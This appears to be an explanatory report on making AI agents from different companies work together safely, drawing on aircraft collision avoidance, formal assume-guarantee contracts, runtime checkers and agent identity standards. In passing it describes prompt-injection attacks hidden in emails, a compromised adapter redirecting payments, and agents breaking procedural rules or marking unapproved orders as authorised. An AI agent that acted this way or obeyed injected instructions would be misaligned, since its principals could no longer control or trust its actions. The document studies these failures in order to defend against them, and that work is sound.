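Drone delivery companies near Dallas coordinate when they plan their flights, much earlier than TCAS, which acts in the last minute before a possible collision. In July 2024, the FAA authorised Zipline and Wing to fly commercial drones in the same airspace, beyond their pilots' sight (FAA, 2024). The companies manage the traffic themselves under FAA oversight. The drones stay below 400 feet and away from crewed aircraft, according to Reed Smith's *FAA approves first commercial drone flights beyond visual line of sight*.

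The industry standard, ASTM F3548-21, defines a planned flight as one or more blocks of airspace, each with a start and end time. Before take-off, the operator's software looks up other companies' plans for the area. If two blocks overlap in both space and time, the operator that planned later normally has to change its route or schedule. For example, two drones can fly over the same street corner if one's block ends before the other's begins. The software must also show that it has the latest version of each relevant plan, which guards against the kind of stale information that misled the Gettysburg's crew.

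As with TCAS, companies share very little. A competitor learns where and when a drone will fly but doesn't need to know what it carries or how it chose its route. Wing says its arrangement with a rival, Flytrex, was the first in the United States in which two commercial delivery services used this technology in daily operations in shared airspace.

Flytrex counted 17 operators and service providers in the wider US programme by January 2026. DRONELIFE (2026) reported in June that the Dallas operation had recorded no conflicts. This is encouraging, but the strength of the evidence depends on how many flights could have conflicted. If 10,000 flights had crossed other companies' areas without a conflict, the true rate could still plausibly be as high as 3 in 10,000. Planning can't prevent every collision, because wind or a fault can push a drone out of its block of airspace.

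The Dallas flights began under FAA permissions for particular companies. In August 2025 the agency proposed a general rule for flights beyond the pilot's sight, which would also regulate the companies that provide coordination services. That would bring drone operators closer to the position of airlines, which must take part.

### What made these rules work?

TCAS deals with one narrow hazard that instruments can measure. General-purpose AI agents can cause many kinds of harm, including bad purchases, leaked records and deleted files, and no single number measures how close any of them is to happening. But designers can address one hazard at a time. Suppose two wholesalers' agents book the last slot at a clinic's loading bay at the same instant. The hazard is a double booking, each agent can only keep or release the slot, and the clinic can rule that the supplier with the lower account number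 keeps it. The agents don't need to understand each other's business to follow this rule.

The tie-break works only if suppliers can't choose their account numbers or obtain extra ones. Governments assign aircraft addresses, but an agent on an open network might register repeatedly until it gets a favourable number.

Having few possible actions also helps. An aircraft that must avoid another can go up or down, and once one has chosen, the other goes the opposite way. A purchasing agent also often has just two options, buying or waiting, but waiting can harm patients if the order is for dialysis fluid, so the rule also needs a time limit and a person who will answer before it expires. Negotiating a contract involves far too many possible actions for a rule this simple.

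Certification is harder to carry over to language models. Before TCAS became compulsory, one airline flew a prototype for about 900 hours with its displays hidden from the pilots, then an improved version for about 1,200 hours with pilots free to follow its instructions. Two other airlines flew later equipment for more than 4,500 hours. Regulators could then approve equipment whose logic stayed the same until the next version. A language model can respond differently to small changes in wording, and its developer may replace it within months.

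Designers could avoid certifying the whole model by putting the rule in a small conventional program between the agent and the outside world. Unlike TCAS II, which can only advise, this program could enforce the rule, for example by blocking any irreversible purchase that lacks a named person's approval. Its weak point would be the information it relies on. TCAS gets its altitude from an instrument, but if the purchasing agent fills in the approver's name itself, the program is checking only the agent's claim that the person approved. An approval sent directly from the approver's device would be much better evidence.

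TCAS became mandatory only after decades and several disasters. Congress acted after an airliner and a private aircraft collided over Cerritos, California, in 1986, and by the end of 1993 every passenger aircraft with more than 30 seats had to carry TCAS II in US airspace. No regulator imposes a comparable rule on AI agents in general. A marketplace could impose one on its members, and a company can sometimes protect itself without waiting for others. If a clinic's agent refuses to order until the seller confirms what "authorised" means, the clinic is protected from the first day, much as TCAS protects an aircraft from nearby aircraft that lack it.

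Pilots did not always obey TCAS, even though the equipment was compulsory. Before version 7.0, it sometimes told a descending crew to climb, or a climbing crew to descend, when the pilots were probably about to level off anyway. Pilots ignored most of these advisories. The designers changed the software to advise levelling off first, which matched what pilots already intended. A rule for AI agents would likewise need few false alarms, or companies would look for ways around it.

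Neither crew gains from a collision, but a seller may gain from treating an unclear order as final. A rule for that case would need a penalty or a check that the seller does not control, in addition to a clear message and a tie-break.

The Überlingen collision shows that everyone also has to know which instruction takes priority, a condition that is easy to overlook when designing the messages. An AI agent may receive a deadline from its principal, a spending limit from the finance department and a request to wait from another company's agent. If one agent puts the deadline first and its partner assumes that the request to wait comes first, they can cause the harm that both rules were meant to prevent, even though each is following a sensible rule. Developers would have to agree on the order of priority before the agents interact, and test it with conflicting instructions that arrive seconds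 apart.

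## Can formal contracts make combinations of agents safe?

TCAS works partly because its designers specified exactly what each aircraft needs from the other. An assume-guarantee contract does this for any component, in a form that software can check. It pairs a promise about the component with the conditions its surroundings must meet for the promise to apply. If each agent's promise meets the conditions in the other's contract, their builders can in principle show that the pair is safe without examining either agent's internal workings.

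### What a contract promises

In this theory, a behaviour is one complete possible history. For a purchase, it would include the messages the agents send, whether a person approves the order and whether the factory starts work. The assumption *A* is the set of behaviours in which the component's surroundings act as it requires. The guarantee *G* is the set of behaviours in which the component's promise holds.

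Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo (2026), in *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts*, take their definition from *Contracts for System Design* by Benveniste and colleagues (2018). If *M* is the set of behaviours a component can produce, the component meets its contract when

*M* ∩ *A* ⊆ *G*

A component meets its contract if it keeps its promise whenever its surroundings satisfy the contract's assumptions. For example, a refund agent might promise to stay within the authorised limit, assuming that a policy service supplies valid limits. If the service supplies an invalid limit, the agent meets its contract whatever it refunds, even if the refund causes harm.

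Two basic checks catch useless contracts. A contract is consistent if some component could meet it, and compatible if some environment could satisfy its assumption. A seller's contract that assumed every order was both final and cancellable would be incompatible, because no buyer could satisfy that assumption.

One contract refines another if a component that meets the new one can safely replace a component that met the old one. It is enough that the new contract assumes no more and promises no less:

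*A*(old) ⊆ *A*(new) and *G*(new) ⊆ *G*(old)

A wholesaler that promises delivery within two days of any order can safely switch to an agent that promises delivery within one day. It can't safely switch to one that promises this only for orders placed before noon, because a clinic that orders in the afternoon would lose the promise it relied on.

When two components are composed, meaning they run together, only the behaviours that both allow can occur (*M*₁ ∩ *M*₂), and each component is part of the other's environment. Suppose the first needs nothing from the second, and its guarantee implies the second's assumption (*G*₁ ⊆ *A*₂). The first then always meets its guarantee, which satisfies the second's assumption, so both guarantees hold. In *Proof-Carrying Contracts*, Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi (2026) mention the interface theories of de Alfaro and Henzinger (2001) alongside contracts, since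 both organise interactions through specified interfaces. This approach appeals to companies because each has to disclose its agent's interface but not how the agent works.

### Promises that depend on each other

This argument fails if each promise depends on the other. Suppose a clinic's agent and a wholesaler's agent both keep a record of the clinic's reserve stock. Each promises to report the right number as long as the other's last report was right. If both records start at 40 units when the clinic has only 14, the agents can keep copying each other's figure forever. Both would meet their contracts even though the number is never right, because the assumption in each contract is false.

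The remedy is to check the starting point and make each promise depend only on earlier behavior. If both agents start with the right number, and each promises that its next report will be right provided all earlier reports were, neither can make the first wrong report. The starting point is easy to overlook. Ciliberto and colleagues note that nobody has observed the state of the system when the parties sign, so contracts in their design begin inactive, and a control program activates one only in a state that satisfies its terms.

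Ordering the promises works for promises that something bad will never happen, but less easily for promises that something good will eventually happen. If the clinic promises to pay once the goods arrive, and the wholesaler promises to ship once the payment arrives, both can wait forever without breaking a promise. An escrow solves this by having a third party hold the money first. In the design by Ciliberto and colleagues, software releases the money when the seller's agent proves that the work is complete, and the client cannot withhold it.

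### The "authorised" order as two contracts

The clinic's order for a water-treatment unit involves four facts, each true or false:

- *s*: the clinic's agent sends the order marked "authorised"
- *b*: the price is within budget
- *h*: a person has approved the purchase
- *f*: the factory starts work

With ⇒ for "implies", the companies' contracts contain these conditions:

- The clinic's guarantee: *s* ⇒ *b*
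- The seller's assumption: *s* ⇒ *h*
- The seller's guarantee: *f* ⇒ *h*

The seller's agent starts the factory only for orders marked "authorised" (*f* ⇒ *s*). If its assumption is true, a person has approved every unit that goes into production, so the agent meets its contract. The clinic's agent also meets its contract, but the two contracts fit together only if the clinic's guarantee implies the seller's assumption. For an order marked "authorised", there are four possibilities.

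| Within budget? | Approved by a person? | Clinic's guarantee | Seller's assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Holds | Holds |
| Yes | No | Holds | Fails |
| No | Yes | Fails | Holds |
| No | No | Fails | Fails |

The order that cost the clinic €38,000 was within budget but not approved. The clinic's agent kept its promise. The seller's agent also met its contract, but only because the assumption in that contract was false, which meant its guarantee did not apply. That guarantee would have ensured that nothing was final before the manager's review the next morning, as the clinic had assumed.

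A program could find the mismatch immediately by listing the four cases, but only if the contracts treat budget and approval as separate facts. If both companies had written *a* for "authorised", the clinic would have promised *a*, the seller would have assumed *a*, and the check would have passed even though they meant different things by it. Much of the benefit of formal contracts may therefore come from preparing them, when each company has to define "authorised" using facts that the other can also check.

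The clinic could repair the mismatch by strengthening its guarantee to *s* ⇒ (*b* and *h*), so that its agent marks an order "authorised" only if it is within budget and a person has approved it. The new guarantee implies the seller's assumption. It also refines the clinic's old contract, so sellers that relied only on the budget check could still do so. However, large orders would have to wait for the manager.

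Alternatively, the seller could drop its assumption and ask for evidence of approval before starting the factory. This would protect the seller even from buyers that never changed their contracts, but each order would require one more message.

The timing of the check also matters. Bensalem, Dong and colleagues (2026) argue in *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* that a safeguard can't certify a fact before the relevant information exists. In their example, a care robot has to visit three rooms. Software can check the plan against residents' rest hours before the robot moves. Information that one room is closed for a clinical procedure becomes available only later, and the software can check for an imminent collision only while the robot is moving.

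They conclude that safe agents need at least three separately certified layers. This depends on treating intent, surroundings and physical motion as separate kinds of safety, and a purchasing agent has no motion to control. But the point about timing applies to the clinic. The manager hasn't yet decided on the evening of the order, so no check of the message can certify the decision. The check has to come later, just before the factory starts.

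### Checking actions as they happen

Xiao and colleagues built ContrAgent, a program that sits between an agent and its tools and checks the agent's actions against contracts as it works. It turns each contract into a small state machine that reads the actions one by one. The checks do not use a language model. Contracts can cover the order, number and contents of actions. For example, one contract requires approval before any refund and limits refunds to $42. If the agent has approval but proposes $50, ContrAgent blocks the refund and can send the agent the reason.

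In contract theory, a component need not keep its guarantee if its assumption is broken. ContrAgent instead blocks an action that would permanently break an assumption or a guarantee, and reports which one failed. If the seller used ContrAgent and it could read the clinic's approval records, it would block the call to the factory and report that the buyer had not met the seller's assumption. If it could read only the status field, it would read "authorised" and allow the order.

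The tests of ContrAgent used customer-service tasks in seven fields, such as banking and healthcare, with Gemini 2.5 Flash as the agent. The written procedures allowed some tasks and forbade others.

| Safeguard | Allowed tasks completed | Forbidden tasks blocked | Extra time per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91% | 32% | – |
| Procedures in the agent's prompt | 64% | 94% | 0.9 seconds |
| A second model judges each action | 24% | 98% | 1.3 seconds |
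| ContrAgent | 90% | 98% | 0.1 seconds |

With a weaker model, the prompt blocked only 45 per cent of forbidden tasks, while ContrAgent still blocked 98 per cent. It completed fewer allowed tasks (68 per cent), because a contract can't make the agent more competent.

The results are strong, but the conditions were favourable because the benchmark states its procedures explicitly and the researchers built the contracts from them. Two of the three researchers also work for Sponsio Labs, which makes the software that ContrAgent was developed from.

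ContrAgent did less well against instructions that attackers had hidden in emails and other data. In replays of recorded attacks on 22 models, it reduced the attacks' success rate from 18.0 to 5.3 per cent. In 82 per cent of the attacks it missed, the agent made no harmful tool call. Some of these attacks worked through the agent's written reply instead. Missing such attacks matters when agents deal with each other, because one agent can mislead another just by sending it a message.

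An agent can break a contract without causing serious harm. In another benchmark, Claude 3.7 completed between 25 and 60 per cent of tasks on all four attempts, depending on the field, but it broke at least one rule on every one of those tasks. Most of the violations were of a rule against writing to the user and calling a tool in the same turn. Without that rule, the share of tasks it completed on all four attempts with no violation rose to between 19 and 59 per cent.

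### Proof before each action

Ciliberto and colleagues propose a stricter arrangement, in which an agent must prove that each action respects the contract before the action can run. The agent works inside an isolated environment called the Airlock, and can affect the outside world only through tools that the Airlock controls. The Airlock has a model of what each tool can do. For an action in state *s*, it asks for a proof that

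for every state *s*′ that the action could lead to, *s*′ satisfies the contract

The proof must also cover everything the agent cannot see and anything that might change while it prepares the proof. Suppose a family hires a travel agency's agent and sets a limit of €2,000, including fees. The agent has already committed €900 and wants to book a hotel that could charge up to €1,200. It would have to prove that €2,100 is within the limit, which is false, so the booking can't run. Proofs can be hard to find but are easy to check, so the Airlock leaves finding them to the agent.

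The agent must also prove that the Airlock's model covers the action. Otherwise, an action outside the model would pass because the model listed no bad outcomes for it. Similarly, the seller's agent in the "authorised" example met its contract simply because the contract's assumption was false.

Some terms are too vague for a formula, for example whether a hotel suits a family. For these, the parties agree in advance on a procedure, such as asking a particular model with a fixed prompt, and accept its recorded verdict, so the agent can't keep asking until it gets a better rating. Two companies could settle a disputed word the same way, but both would then depend on the quality of that model's judgement.

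The main theorem is that the contract's terms always hold while the contract is active, whatever the agent does, even if it is malicious. The researchers formalised the framework in Lean, software that checks mathematical proofs. A clause barring factory orders without a record of a named person's approval would have stopped the seller's agent, because the agent could not have proved that the record existed.

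The theorem does not show that the system is practical. The researchers report no trials with working agents, so it is unclear how often agents would find proofs in time. An agent that never found one would be safe but useless. The researchers suggest that future tests count completed tasks and rejected actions as well as violations.

They also describe how to combine modules, such as one for payments and one for bookings, without proving everything again, provided that running them together causes no change that either module's description left out. For example, a merchant can safely charge an earlier payment while the agent is booking a hotel if the payment module's description allows for charges that arrive while the module is idle. Keeping separate records is not enough, because an action in one module can still affect the other, as may have happened with the track numbers on the Vincennes.

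### When information changes along the way

An order often passes through several programs before it takes effect. A gateway may approve it, and an adapter may then translate it into the next system's format. Zheng and Yang, of the security company ZAST.AI, examine the gaps between such steps in *CONTINUITY* (2026).

In their example, a gateway approves a payment to "merchant 9", and a faulty or compromised adapter replaces that name with an attacker's bank account. The adapter's signature is genuine and the payment tool is on the approved list. If a later program issues a permit for that exact payment, the permit matches too. Every check passes, but none compares the account with the merchant the gateway approved.

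The remedy is to give each step a contract that lists which fields it must leave alone, which it may change, and how it may change them. If the adapter changes the destination, it must attach a trusted directory's statement linking the merchant to the new account. A final check confirms that the approval is still valid, matches the exact action and has not been used before.

Zheng and Yang tested the design against 2,560 attacks, covering 20 variations of each of 32 types of fault in each of four settings, and none caused harm. The best incomplete set-up, which checked policy at the gateway and the exact action at the end but not the step between, let 65.6 per cent of attacks through. The full system also completed all 700 legitimate tasks and referred all 200 unclear ones for further approval. Checking the whole chain took about 4 milliseconds.

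The number of attacks makes the evidence look stronger than it is. The 65.6 per cent failure rate matches 21 out of 32, which suggests that each type of fault gave the same result in every setting and variation. The test is therefore closer to 32 observations than 2,560. The researchers chose the faults and fed them in directly without running a language model, and they warn against treating the result as a real-world failure rate. The test is best understood as a check on whether the program enforces the rules they gave it.

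Removing individual protections was more informative. Harm returned in 24 of the 128 combinations of fault and setting without the rules on what each step may change. It also returned in 24 combinations when agents could reach the outside world by a route that bypassed the final check. A company could therefore have excellent contracts for its ordering system and still be exposed if its agent could place the same order through a web browser.

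### Promises that usually hold

A language model can respond differently to the same request, so its developer can rarely promise that it will always keep a contract. Suppose the clinic's agent breaks its guarantee on a fraction ε₁ of orders, and the seller's agent on a fraction ε₂. Then

P(at least one breaks its guarantee) ≤ ε₁ + ε₂

If two agents each fail on 1 per cent of orders, at most 2 per cent of orders involve a broken promise, even if the failures are related. The figure is 1 per cent if the agents always fail on the same orders, and 2 per cent if they never do.

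Bensalem and colleagues apply this bound to the care robot. They suppose that its three layers keep their guarantees 95, 90 and 92 per cent of the time. The failure rates add up to 23 per cent, so all three layers work at least 77 per cent of the time. These figures are illustrative, and the researchers ran no experiments.

They also give a more precise calculation, in which each later layer's success rate covers only the cases that earlier layers handled correctly. With rates of 95, 94 and 96 per cent, this gives

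0.95 × 0.94 × 0.96 ≈ 0.857

A third formula in the paper is wrong. The paper adds the rates at which pairs of layers fail together to the 77 per cent and presents the result, 83 per cent, as a minimum. But the formula counts a case in which all three layers fail as safe, so the result is a maximum. The paper's exact calculation from the same figures gives 82.6 per cent.

Even the simple bound can mislead, because it covers only broken guarantees. Suppose the clinic's and the seller's agents each keep their guarantees on 99.9 per cent of orders, but managers later reject 5 per cent of the orders marked "authorised". At most 0.2 per cent of orders involve a broken guarantee, but about 5 per cent lead to a purchase that nobody approved. The seller may have measured its 99.9 per cent with buyers that used "authorised" in the same sense as the seller. The bound protects the clinic only if the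 clinic's guarantee implies the seller's assumption.

The bound also becomes useless over many orders. With a failure rate of one in 1,000, the bound on the probability of at least one failure in 1,000 orders is 100 per cent. If failures were independent, the true probability would be about 63 per cent.

Shared weaknesses matter more when one agent is supposed to catch another's mistakes, because a single weakness can defeat both checks at once. This happened with the two agents that relied on the same compromised identity.

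All these calculations need reliable failure rates, which are hard to get. Bensalem and colleagues point out that each step an agent takes depends on earlier ones, so standard statistical methods, which assume independent observations, do not apply. Developers would also have to remeasure the rates after replacing the model. The researchers describe several partial solutions but none that addresses all these problems.

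### What nobody wrote down

Contracts cover only the assumptions that somebody has written down, and this is the central objection to them. Xiao and colleagues applied their customer-service contracts to 5,435 recorded runs in which agents from 23 models had broken the rules, and the contracts caught 75.1 per cent of them. To test whether the checker had missed the others by misreading the records, the researchers gave it perfect information about whether the key action had succeeded. Detection rose only to 75.4 per cent, and they attribute the remaining quarter to gaps in what the contracts covered. The benchmark had explicit written procedures, so gaps between two companies' private rules could well be larger.

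A proof is also about a model of the world, and the model may be wrong. Ciliberto and colleagues trace this point to the software engineers Michael Jackson and Pamela Zave, who in the 1990s distinguished a specification from a requirement. Engineers can build a machine to meet a specification, but a requirement concerns the world in which the machine operates. For example, a machine could meet the specification "the approval field contains a manager's name" even when the requirement "a manager has approved this purchase" is unmet.

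Ciliberto and colleagues divide the gap into two conditions, fidelity and adequacy. Fidelity means the records correctly describe the world. This condition would fail if someone else had used the manager's computer to approve the order. Adequacy means the world is safe whenever the records satisfy the contract. This condition would fail if the manager had approved the unit but nobody had checked that the unit fitted the clinic's plumbing. Zheng and Yang acknowledge the same limit, since their system would preserve a wrong account number if a trusted directory supplied it.

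None of the four studies tested language-model agents whose contracts came from separate organisations. Xiao and colleagues leave combining agents' contracts to future work, and Ciliberto and colleagues develop their method for one agent under one contract. Bensalem and colleagues also cover a single agent, and suggest that a version for several agents would need another layer to trace each instruction back to a verified person. So far, there is much better evidence that contracts can restrict one agent's actions than that they can make a combination of agents safe.

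One reply from supporters is that software could check for problems before the parties sign. Ciliberto and colleagues suggest using an AI system to search for outcomes that satisfy every clause but that the parties would reject, such as a flight and a hotel booked for different dates. For the water-treatment unit, the system might describe a purchase that is within budget but that the manager has not seen, even though the factory has already started building the unit. Both companies would probably recognise the problem at once. The researchers have not tested this idea, and the AI system would have to treat approval as a separate question.

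Another reply is that the remaining assumptions are now about matters such as who holds the payment credentials and whether the supplier's records are accurate, rather than the agent's intentions or reasoning. Auditors can inspect these matters, and the parties can reuse the results when they replace the agent. This is an advantage with language models because their developers update them often.

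The most practical reply is to decide openly who is responsible for each remaining assumption. Ciliberto and colleagues propose a tree that breaks the overall claim of safety into smaller conditions. For each condition, the parties record whether they will prove it, make a named party responsible for it, reduce the risk with tests or monitoring, or accept the risk. For a payment, the Airlock's operator might be responsible for recording each instruction before sending it, and the payment company for respecting its limits. If the payment company later changes its access rules, the parties can trace which contracts depend on them.

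Making someone responsible for an assumption does not make it true, and compensation would not help a dialysis patient who had missed treatment. The tree also can't include an assumption that nobody has noticed, but it could make people more likely to notice one. If the seller had been required to name who was responsible for the claim that "a person has approved every order marked 'authorised'", it would probably have asked the clinic, which would have said the claim was false.

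## Who can set and enforce shared meanings between organisations?

Contracts between agents work only if the companies define the relevant facts the same way, so someone has to set the definitions and enforce them. Who can do this depends on the setting. Reid and colleagues distinguish three: one organisation governs every agent, several organisations share rules, or nobody governs.

### From one authority to none

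A hospital group might run both the agent that orders supplies and the agent that manages its warehouse. If the two use "authorised" differently, staff can read both sets of instructions, choose one meaning and change the programs the same day. They can also log what each agent inferred from every message, which helps them trace a misunderstanding to its source.

Companies that share rules can't read each other's instructions, so they need a binding agreement and common infrastructure, such as software that checks every message. Reid and colleagues compare this setting to a flight from Sydney to Singapore, which passes between two national regulators under ICAO's common rules. The companies may write the rules together, or a marketplace operator may impose them. Trade of this kind is already partly automated. Walmart uses agents from the company Pactum to negotiate with suppliers, although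 people still negotiate for the suppliers.

On the open internet, a company controls only its own agent. Reid and colleagues advise it to treat every unfamiliar partner as potentially hostile, because its agent can't tell a misunderstanding from an attack. The table applies the three settings to the clinic's order for a water-treatment unit.

| | One organisation governs every agent | Several organisations share rules | Nobody governs |
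|---|---|---|---|
| Basis for trust | The organisation knows where each agent came from | The shared rules and whoever runs them | Whatever an agent can verify, if anything |
| Who can define "authorised" | The organisation | The members together, or the platform's operator | The two companies, if they notice the need |
| How to enforce the definition | Change the agents | Reject messages or suspend members | Refuse to deal |
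| Who can test the agents together | The organisation | The members, in a shared test environment | Nobody, unless the two companies arrange it |
| Records after a failure | One set of logs | Each member's logs, joined if the rules require it | Whatever the other company hands over |

A company has some choice over where its agent operates. If a clinic's agent orders only through a marketplace, the clinic gives up some suppliers but gains an operator who can define terms and settle disputes.

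### Agreed definitions and enforced schemas

The simplest step organisations can take together is to write a list of critical terms. Reid and colleagues suggest that the agreement between companies define phrases such as "place order" and "authorise payment" and specify how to settle disputes, because otherwise each company can keep insisting that its own agent acted correctly.

A common list of definitions saves more work as more organisations join. If each of 30 clinics agreed terms separately with each of 20 wholesalers, they would need 600 agreements. With one list, each of the 50 organisations matches its own records to it once. But all 50 have to accept the same definitions, and a clinic that reviews purchases afterwards may want to define "authorised" differently from one that approves them in advance.

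Reid and colleagues give no figures for how much such a list helps. The nearest evidence is the experiment in which a language model handled ambiguous questions better when it was given the possible meanings. A list also doesn't change the programs, so the clinic could sign a definition of "authorised" that requires a named person's approval while its agent kept marking every order within budget as "authorised".

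A marketplace can narrow that gap by enforcing a schema that rejects any order without an approver's name and the time of approval. The clinic's agent had neither, so it would have needed to stop or invent them. Members bear most of the cost because they all have to update their software when the schema changes. Suppliers of agent software may also implement the same standard differently, which could keep some members from using the marketplace's services.

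Engineers at GitHub, whom Reid and colleagues cite, attribute failures between agents to "missing structure, not model capability". Their view supports using schemas, but it is based on one company's experience.

### Repeating an order back

Before an irreversible act, each agent could send the other a structured statement of how it understands the terms. Reid and colleagues recommend such an acknowledgement before any transaction becomes binding.

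A useful confirmation states the consequences of an order, because repeating the same words would achieve little. The F-15 pilots over Iraq exchanged a confirmation, "tally two", that each understood differently, and a reply of "order authorised" from the seller's agent would have given the clinic no new information. A useful reply would state that the factory starts tonight, that the clinic can't cancel afterwards, and that the seller's agent is treating the purchase as approved by a person. The clinic's agent could then look for that approval and find none.

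Confirmation also catches outdated information. In an example from Reid and colleagues, a company lets its agent spend up to $20,000 on servers, then lowers the limit to $10,000 while the agent is negotiating. The agent checked its limit only at the start, so it agrees to a price above the new limit. A last check before the deal would have stopped it, and a cooling-off period would have given the company time to cancel.

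The main drawbacks are delay and the demand on people's attention. *Back to the Future* (August 2026), by staff at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), warns that people who receive too many requests start to approve them without thinking. Attackers already exploit this by repeatedly sending users login prompts until they accept one.

Suppose a clinic places 1,000 orders a month and can't return ten of them. A manager who had to confirm every order would get about 50 requests each working day. Confirming only the ten would mean about one request every two working days. For the other 990, software could compare the two agents' statements and alert a person only when they differ. Reid and colleagues also suggest adding known bad requests to the queue to measure how many the reviewers catch.

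Confirmation is the measure that would most directly have prevented the clinic's loss, but the case for it rests on reasoning and human practice rather than trials with companies' agents. A cooling-off period would also be dangerous for an urgent order of dialysis fluid, so the rule needs exceptions.

### A protocol layer for meaning

In their "Internet of Agents" proposal of November 2025, Fleming and colleagues, who work at Cisco, would build agreement about meaning into the protocol. They propose two new layers above existing web protocols. The lower one standardises message formats and types, such as a request, a refusal or a question. It draws on what MCP and A2A already do. The upper layer handles meaning, in four steps:

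1. One agent lists the dictionaries it supports, with their version numbers. The other picks one, and both agree to use it for the session.
2. Each agent translates its own data into the dictionary's terms.
3. The receiving agent's software checks each message against the dictionary. If a term is missing or has several meanings, the software sends a formal question, and the agents can add the answer to the dictionary.
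4. In large groups, agents vote on changes to their shared information, so that none keeps acting on an old version.

If the chosen dictionary required an approver's name for every purchase, the clinic's agent would have found in the second step that it had no name to provide. A dictionary with only a true-or-false "authorised" field would have let the order pass, just as a schema would. The layer can verify that both agents use the same dictionary, but each company still controls how its own records are translated into the dictionary's terms.

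The extra computation is modest. In the researchers' tests, the full procedure used two model calls for an ambiguous general-knowledge question and one for a clear question. For ambiguous flight bookings, it used one call, compared with about three when the model asked questions in its own way. The procedure also helped Gemma, a weaker model than Claude Sonnet, whose accuracy on those bookings rose to 88 per cent, from 16 per cent when it had to guess.

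These tests covered detecting and clarifying unclear requests, but not the opening negotiation over dictionaries or the voting. Fleming and colleagues also did not study security. That is a serious omission when agents belong to strangers, because a dishonest seller could offer a dictionary whose definitions favour the seller. Someone also has to write the dictionaries, and that requirement contributed to the failure of FIPA-ACL.

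### Testing agents together before they connect

Joint testing could expose mismatches over terms that nobody thought to define. Each company would run its agent in a shared test environment without revealing its instructions. The organisers would send every agent the same valid order and record its response. One seller's agent might start production while another waited for the manager, even though both had accepted the word "authorised". Testers could also delay replies, corrupt messages or make two tools give contradictory results to see whether the agents recover.

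A company that can't arrange this can build mock partners, but they will share its assumptions. A clinic that wrote its own mock seller would probably give it the clinic's definition of "authorised", and the test would pass because both agents shared the same assumptions, as agents do in self-play.

Joint tests soon become expensive. With 30 clinics and 20 wholesalers there are 600 pairs, and each pair would need a new test whenever either company updated its agent. If every company did so once a month, that would mean

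600 × 2 × 12 = 14,400 tests a year

A marketplace could instead test each agent against a standard set of orders with agreed outcomes, which would need only 50 × 12 = 600 tests. If two agents both handle an order as the standard requires, they also agree with each other on it. This method would miss problems that arise only over a long exchange between two particular agents. Any test would also need several runs, because a language model can respond differently each time.

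Reid and colleagues report that several groups are developing shared test environments, but they consider the methods immature. Most tests simplify the setting so much that success in them is weak evidence of success in real use. Test results can also go out of date within months as new agents join a market and existing ones adapt. Testing agents before they are connected is therefore more useful for finding mismatches than for certifying that none remain.

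### What a verified identity proves

An identity check establishes which person or organisation is responsible for an agent. NIST recommends giving each agent its own identifier and credentials, tied to the user or system that operates it. Many people instead lend an agent their own password, so the records can't show whether the person or the agent placed an order. Long-lived access keys don't prove identity either, because anyone who obtains one can use it.

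With a verified identity, the seller knows whom to bill and whom to hold responsible if something goes wrong. Identity also makes reputations more reliable, since a dishonest agent can't return under another name. On Moltbook, a social network for agents, security researchers linked more than 1.5 million agents to only about 17,000 people, an average of roughly 88 agents each, so fifty agents that vouched for a seller there might all belong to one person.

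Knowing an agent's identity doesn't establish what it will do, just as a correct IFF reply shows whose aircraft is approaching but not what its pilot will do next. The clinic's order came from the clinic's genuine account. NIST staff warn that even an agent with strictly limited permissions may exploit a weakness or find credentials that someone left behind.

Some newer standards attach detailed permissions to an agent's identity. For example, a credential could allow the clinic's agent to request quotations but not to make purchases above €10,000. With that limit in place, the seller's software could have refused the €38,000 order without interpreting "authorised". This would be a large improvement, but both companies would still have to agree on when a request becomes a purchase.

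Issuing the credentials to agents is straightforward inside a company or a marketplace, but no widely trusted body does this on the open internet. Reid and colleagues contrast this with secure websites, which can get their certificates from Let's Encrypt, a free automated service. They also point out that cancelling a credential is difficult once an agent has it. Existing decentralised systems make credentials expire quickly, which limits the damage from theft but is awkward for an agent that runs for months.

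### Standards work in late 2026

NIST launched its AI Agent Standards Initiative on 17 February 2026. National Law Review's *NIST's AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026) describes two early consultations, one on agent security and the other on a concept paper about agent identity and authorisation. That paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and Artificial Intelligence Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), proposed a project to demonstrate how existing identity standards can apply to agents.

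The paper drew more than 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026), the notice for a conference talk on 10 November. By then NIST had published its August post on identity and a second post on design principles, *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026), but the notice still described the demonstration project as a plan.

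The project's scope limits what it can do for companies that have never dealt with each other. Hogan Lovells, a law firm, reports that the project does not aim to manage access for external agents from untrusted sources, although later versions may. It therefore starts with the cases where shared meanings are easiest to enforce. In this work, "authorisation" means permission to use a system or its data, so a standard could establish whether the clinic's agent may submit orders but leave open whether the manager has approved a particular order.

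NIST can't compel companies to adopt its work, but Pillsbury, another law firm, notes that NIST's frameworks often influence what regulators expect and what conditions buyers set. For example, a hospital group could require its suppliers to follow them. In its response to NIST, a group at the OpenID Foundation (2026), which develops identity standards, said that the identity systems organisations have installed don't give answers as detailed as agents need.

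International work is at a similar stage. In May 2026, researchers, AI companies and government safety institutes met in Singapore to agree on research priorities, including adversarial testing of several agents together and infrastructure to identify agents and trace their actions. They also set out ten principles for managing agents, among them traceable identity and the stability of multi-agent systems, but considered practices for multi-agent systems less settled than some others.

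### Detailed vocabularies or flexible language

People who favour detailed vocabularies want a published definition for every important term, so that software can check it and an arbitrator can apply it. People who favour flexible language reply that a committee can't keep up with changes in a trade. A model can interpret a condition that no dictionary includes, such as "hold this order if the building inspection fails".

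The best defence of a standard vocabulary is that it doesn't need to cover the whole trade. A dozen terms might determine when a company can no longer recover its money, goods or data, and those could have fixed definitions while everything else stayed in ordinary language. Opponents can reply that companies don't know in advance which terms those are. In the wholesaler's case, "deadline" seemed harmless for months, until a busy week delayed shipping.

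That answer is a good reason not to rely on definitions alone, but it doesn't justify leaving "authorised" undefined. A workable approach would be to set fixed definitions for the terms that control irreversible acts, and to require agents to state how they interpret any free text that affects such an act. Those stated interpretations would give companies a chance to find terms missing from their list of definitions.

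### Common standards and common failures

A standard that every company adopts can spread a mistake to all of them. Agents built on the same model pose a related risk because they tend to make the same errors. Reid and colleagues warn that companies may depend on the same few models without knowing it, because a partner has no duty to disclose its supplier unless the shared rules require it.

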